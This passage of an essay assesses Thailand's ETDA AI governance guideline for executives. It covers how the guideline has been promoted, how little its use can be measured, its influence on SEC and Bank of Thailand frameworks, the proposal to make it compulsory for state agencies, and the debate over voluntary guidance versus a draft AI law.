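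Neither Thai guideline seems to have been written for such agents. AIGC defines generative AI as technology that creates content in response to a person's instructions, and most of the twelve risks it lists concern what a system produces or what people do with it. An organization with agents can still use ETDA's four criteria but has to add its own rules about which accounts an agent may use, how much it may spend and who monitors it while it works.

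### Flexibility and the people who bear the risk

The bus company chooses its own risk appetite, but passengers and other road users would suffer if the drowsiness camera failed. A company with good insurance might accept a failure rate that its passengers would not. ETDA asks organizations to analyze harm to individuals and society, but each organization then judges the result by its own standard. ASEAN's expanded guide has the same weakness because it lets developers or deployers determine the acceptable level of risk.

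The presentation says an organization should gain acceptance from "relevant stakeholders" after choosing a level of human involvement. This is one way outsiders might be protected. Passengers ought to count as stakeholders, but the slides do not define the term, so a company could decide that asking its shareholders is enough.

There are still good reasons for flexibility. No single error rate could suit both seat forecasts and drowsiness warnings. Most of the guideline's readers were beginners. A 2024 survey by ETDA and Thailand's National Science and Technology Development Agency found that 17.8% of organizations already used AI and 73% planned to, according to Bangkok Post's *Survey says strong appetite to adopt AI among Thai firms*. A long set of compulsory scores might have discouraged many of them, or led them to treat scoring as paperwork. Fixed rules also become outdated quickly,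 as the chatbot example did.

These arguments work well against uniform thresholds but less well against sample thresholds, which beginners are the most likely to need. They also don't justify letting a company decide alone how much danger strangers should accept. Laws usually address that problem, and the draft principles that Leesa-nguansuk described in 2025 would sort AI systems into prohibited, high-risk and general uses. Until such a law takes effect, the bus company could set a separate, stricter limit for injuries to passengers and other road users, and ask an outside road safety expert to approve it before the camera goes into the first bus.

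## How the guideline has been taken up

Since 2023 ETDA has promoted the guideline widely, and the securities regulator has referred businesses to it. The number of organizations that follow it is hard to establish. State agencies may soon have to, because ETDA proposed in June 2026 to make AI governance guidance compulsory for them.

### Promotion and training

Most of ETDA's visible effort has gone into teaching. The Center's experts were already teaching executives in September 2023, and ETDA now trains trainers as well. GovInsider reports that this program started with 40 trainers and aims to reach 3,000 executives by 2027. That is 75 executives per trainer, or three or four classes each, so the target looks feasible. But even if every executive came from a different organization, each organization would have only one trained person, and a council needs several.

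Some of the training is for people outside business. After a student used generative AI to alter a classmate's picture and shared it, ETDA started a pilot program for schools. It has trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics and simplified its guidance on generative AI for use in teaching.

ETDA's largest event was AI Governance Week 2026, which ran in Bangkok from June 29 to July 3. The organizers expected at least 1,000 people, and more than 1,000 came while more than 24,000 watched online, according to press releases on ThaiPR.NET (June and July 2026). The event had 51 sessions and 77 speakers from 53 organizations. Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Meta ran workshops where people practiced checking AI's answers and protecting data.

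These figures count the people reached and don't measure whether their organizations changed their practices. An online viewer may have watched all five days or only ten minutes, and a manager who attended may have set up a council afterward or done nothing. To find out what changed, ETDA would have to contact the participants six months later and ask, for example, whether their organization now has a list of its AI systems and whether anyone has delayed a launch because of a risk.

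### Use inside organizations

There is little evidence that organizations use the guideline. The companies named on ETDA's page about the Center have received advice or training, but this does not prove that they have a working council. Companies that do have one may have created it for other reasons. A large insurer, for example, might set one up to satisfy its regulator.

Figures on how many organizations have completed ETDA's AI Readiness Scan, or how they scored, are hard to find.

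The 2024 survey by ETDA and the National Science and Technology Development Agency measured AI adoption, so it is more useful for judging demand for guidance than use of it. It does not show how many organizations had a council or had assessed a risk. The government's research and innovation policy office and two partners produced the Thailand AI Readiness Index (2026). Readiness also differs from compliance, because a company with excellent data and skilled engineers may still have nobody accountable for its chatbot.

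Post Today reports that about 88% of organizations worldwide use AI but only 8% have a thorough governance framework, which suggests how large the gap could be. The share of Thai organizations with such a framework would be more useful to know than any attendance count.

At the opening of AI Governance Week, Chaichanok Chidchob, the digital economy minister, said Thailand ranked second in the world for social acceptance of AI and eleventh for the effectiveness of its AI governance. The opening press release presents such rankings as a sign that Thai AI governance is moving from policy to practice. They are weak evidence for that because they compare countries, and a country could rank second for social acceptance even if most of its companies had never assessed an AI risk.

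There seems to be no published study of whether organizations comply with the guideline or whether compliance reduces harm. Researchers could start one without much difficulty by asking fifty organizations for the minutes of their council meetings, counting how often the council changed or stopped a project, and comparing complaints about AI with those at organizations without a council. The comparison would be rough because careful organizations are more likely to set up councils.

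### Influence on other rules

The Center's 2024 guideline on generative AI uses the 2023 guideline as its starting framework. Because both are the Center's own work, this is weaker evidence of influence than rules from other Thai authorities that draw on the 2023 guideline would be.

The clearest case is *กรอบการกำกับดูแลการใช้งานปัญญาประดิษฐ์ (Artificial Intelligence) และการเรียนรู้ของเครื่อง (Machine Learning) ในตลาดทุน*, a framework for capital market businesses that Thailand's Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published in December 2023, a few months after ETDA promoted its guideline. The SEC recommends that a firm appoint a committee to set its AI strategy and policy and to monitor and evaluate the results. It also recommends that the firm define the responsibilities of staff and other stakeholders and include AI risks in its general risk management. In a footnote to this advice,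 the SEC refers readers to ETDA's guideline for executives, which it also lists in the bibliography.

The committee's work closely resembles the council's cycle of direction, monitoring and evaluation, but the footnote only recommends the guideline as further reading and does not attribute the SEC's wording to ETDA. The SEC also consulted the Thai ethics guideline, the European Commission's ethics guidelines, a report by the international body of securities regulators, and principles from the financial authorities of Singapore and the Netherlands.

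On some points the SEC went further than ETDA. It defines human-in-the-loop and human-over-the-loop much as ETDA does, but advises firms not to run high-risk business processes with systems that people cannot control or stop. Staff should be able to take part in the system's decisions, or at least have an emergency switch tested before launch. A broker whose software places orders for clients would need such a switch, because a faulty program can lose a lot of money in a minute. The SEC also recommends that IT audits cover AI systems, and holds a firm responsible for the results even when it bought the product from someone else.

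The SEC revised the framework in August 2026. The new edition's bibliography lists the ethics guideline and the Center's generative AI guideline but not the guideline for executives. The new edition distinguishes developers, customizers and users, much like the Center's makers, customizers and adopters. The shared word "customizer" suggests that the SEC borrowed from the Center, although the SEC cites no source next to the definitions.

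The revised edition also covers AI agents, which ETDA's levels of human involvement handle badly. If an agent can take actions that affect investors or the market, the SEC suggests that the firm give it a verifiable identity tied to a responsible person. The system should record each proposed action, then allow it, send it to a person for approval, or refuse it, depending on the risk. The firm should keep a log outside the agent's control. The SEC cites a 2026 white paper from Singapore's monetary authority for this advice, rather than ETDA.

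The SEC's framework is a handbook, but a firm would be unwise to ignore it. The SEC warns that regulators may ask a firm to list its AI uses and their risk levels, describe its dependence on outside suppliers, and provide figures on errors and human intervention. It also supplies sample questions to help a firm prepare, including whether it has defined its risk appetite. A firm without anything like ETDA's council would struggle to answer these questions.

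The evidence of uptake is weaker for the Bank of Thailand, which issued AI risk guidelines for banks, other financial institutions and payment providers on September 12, 2025. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Issues AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Service Providers* (2025) explains that boards and senior managers are accountable for AI, and that institutions should set a risk appetite, manage risks throughout the AI lifecycle and match human oversight to the risk. All of this resembles ETDA's guideline. The Bank also expects institutions to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to let them contact a member of staff.

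The Bank of Thailand may have arrived at similar advice without using ETDA's guideline. Tilleke & Gibbins names fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency as the Bank's example of a responsible AI framework, and does not mention ETDA. Singapore's monetary authority published principles under those four headings in 2018. Tilleke & Gibbins also says, in its account of the June 2025 draft, that the guidelines supplement the Bank's existing ones on IT risk, outside suppliers, data governance and market conduct. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *Thailand Issues New AI Guidance for Financial Services* (2025) describes the Bank's document as voluntary, like ETDA's.

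In 2025, the insurance regulator issued its own AI governance guideline and the national cybersecurity agency issued one on AI security. As more such guidelines appear, banks, brokers and insurers need ETDA's general advice less. That advice probably matters most to organizations such as the bus company or the travel agency, whose regulators, if they have any, are less likely to have written about AI.

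### The proposal for state agencies

In June 2026, ETDA proposed to start enforcing AI governance guidelines within months in every state agency that uses AI. GovInsider repeats a Bangkok Post quote from ETDA's executive director, Chaichana Mitrpant, who said that once approved, "it will transition from a voluntary guideline to a mandatory framework". GovInsider does not name the document, and it is unclear whether the government has since approved the proposal.

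If ETDA meant the 2023 guideline, every agency with an AI system would need a council, a strategy and a way to supervise the system. If it meant the generative AI guideline, the rule might cover a ministry's chatbot but not a public hospital's program for reading X-rays. ETDA could also write a new document for the public sector.

Either existing guideline would need some work before it became a rule. An inspector can check whether a council includes a senior executive, but can check whether an agency keeps risks within its risk appetite only if the agency has written that limit down. The government would also have to decide who inspects agencies, when they must comply and what happens if they don't. Fining a state agency mostly moves public money around, so it might work better to withhold the agency's AI budget until it has named the people responsible.

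Thai PBS Policy Watch (November 2026) reports a preliminary count of about 2.58 billion baht in AI-related spending in the 2027 budget, across 113 projects or outputs at 90 agencies.

The same article describes a separate framework from the Public Sector Development Commission, which works on bureaucratic reform. The cabinet took note of the framework on November 10, 2026. The commission wants agencies to work more efficiently, avoid paying twice for similar systems and make public services easier to use. The framework is mainly a plan for using more AI and sharing it better, so it does not replace ETDA's guidance or make it compulsory, but it does make the question of supervision more urgent.

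The commission's own office already uses AI for work that needs supervision. In a trial, AI helped assess how far agencies had modernized. It took about 23 minutes per agency, compared with about 540 for a human assessor, and agreed with the assessors about 70% of the time. Staff still have to check the results. A council at the office would want to know why the other 30% of results differed, since an agency could get a poor rating because the software misread its evidence. The office also uses AI to analyze job applicants' written answers, which a selection committee then considers. A mistake in that analysis could keep an applicant from getting a job, and the applicant might never find out about it.

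### The Center's new form and the draft law

The Center has become the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC), which affects the guideline because the staff are turning to newer tools. According to Post Today, AIGPC's four tasks are developing guidelines and tools, monitoring AI risks and laws, training people, and advising organizations. AIGPC plans to share its tools with other countries in Southeast Asia.

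One of these tools is a playbook for assessing an AI system's ethical impact, which Thailand adapted from a UNESCO method. An organization using it states its aims, identifies the people affected, assesses the risks, puts safeguards in place before use, names someone responsible and checks the results afterward. Much of this process overlaps with the guideline, but under the playbook an organization identifies the people affected near the start. ETDA has also developed a version for schools, in which teachers, parents and students look for risks together.

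When Post Today summarized ETDA's approach in November 2026, it still described the guideline's three components. Executives may increasingly learn these ideas from a course or playbook without reading the 2023 document.

Thailand's draft AI law could change the guideline's role. In June 2026 the government planned to finalize the draft, but in mid-November Post Today reported that ETDA was still pushing for the country's first AI law. ETDA also plans a governance sandbox. In other fields, a sandbox usually lets organizations test new products under a regulator's supervision.

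If the final law follows the principles that officials discussed in 2025, it will impose special duties for high-risk uses. An organization would then need people to identify those uses and keep the records, and it could use the guideline as a manual for assigning that work. But if the law prescribes its own structure, organizations will follow that and may well stop using the guideline.

### Whether voluntary guidance is enough

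Part of the case for starting with voluntary guidance, according to the July press release, is that a law cannot work if policymakers, executives, developers and users lack the understanding or the tools to apply it. The release also reports that the Council of State, the government's legal advisers, believes law should protect people without burdening innovation more than necessary. At AI Governance Week, Chaichana compared AI governance to Thai massage, which has to be adapted to the person, and argued that a single framework cannot suit every organization.

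The guideline also has the advantage of speed. ETDA could publish it without waiting for parliament, and the SEC was referring firms to it before the end of the same year. The draft law is still unfinished three years later.

Chaichanok, the minister, argues instead that governance creates trust and that trust leads people to adopt AI, so organizations have their own reasons to govern it well. That is plausible when customers can see the difference, since a shop whose chatbot keeps inventing prices will lose business. It is less plausible when they can't, as on the bus company's night service. Passengers there don't know how often the drowsiness camera fails, so a careful company gains little from them over a careless one.

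Thai officials admitted that the 2021 ethics guideline was not widely used, which is some of the best evidence that voluntary guidance changes little. By 2025 Sak Segkhoonthod of ETDA had come to support an AI law. A year later ETDA proposed compulsory rules for state agencies, which suggests that it no longer expected persuasion to be enough for them.

Spring News (August 2026) treats the move to AIGPC as a test of how far written principles can become processes that someone can check. ETDA plans to make impact assessments and risk testing part of AI governance. If organizations can skip these too, the new tools could have the same problem as the old guideline.

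A company that has no one in charge of AI faces no fine for ignoring ETDA's guideline, whereas companies that break Thailand's personal data law can be fined. In August 2024 the data protection authorities announced their first administrative fine under that law, 7 million baht, as Tilleke & Gibbins reports. The company had no data protection officer, although it handled the data of more than 100,000 people. It also had weak security and was late to report a leak of customers' details to phone scammers. The authorities ordered it to improve its security and train its staff.

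The same case is also a reason not to expect too much from a law. The data protection act dates from 2019, but the first fine came about five years later, after the leak had done widespread damage. An AI law with few inspectors could take just as long to enforce.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep most of the guideline voluntary and make a few easily checked duties compulsory. These could include listing the organization's AI systems, naming a person responsible for each and reporting serious failures. State agencies are the right place to start because the public often cannot go elsewhere. For example, one winner of the public sector's 2026 AI competition was PIT Chat, a Revenue Department system that helps people file their income tax. Unlike a bank's customers, taxpayers who got bad advice from it could not switch to another provider.
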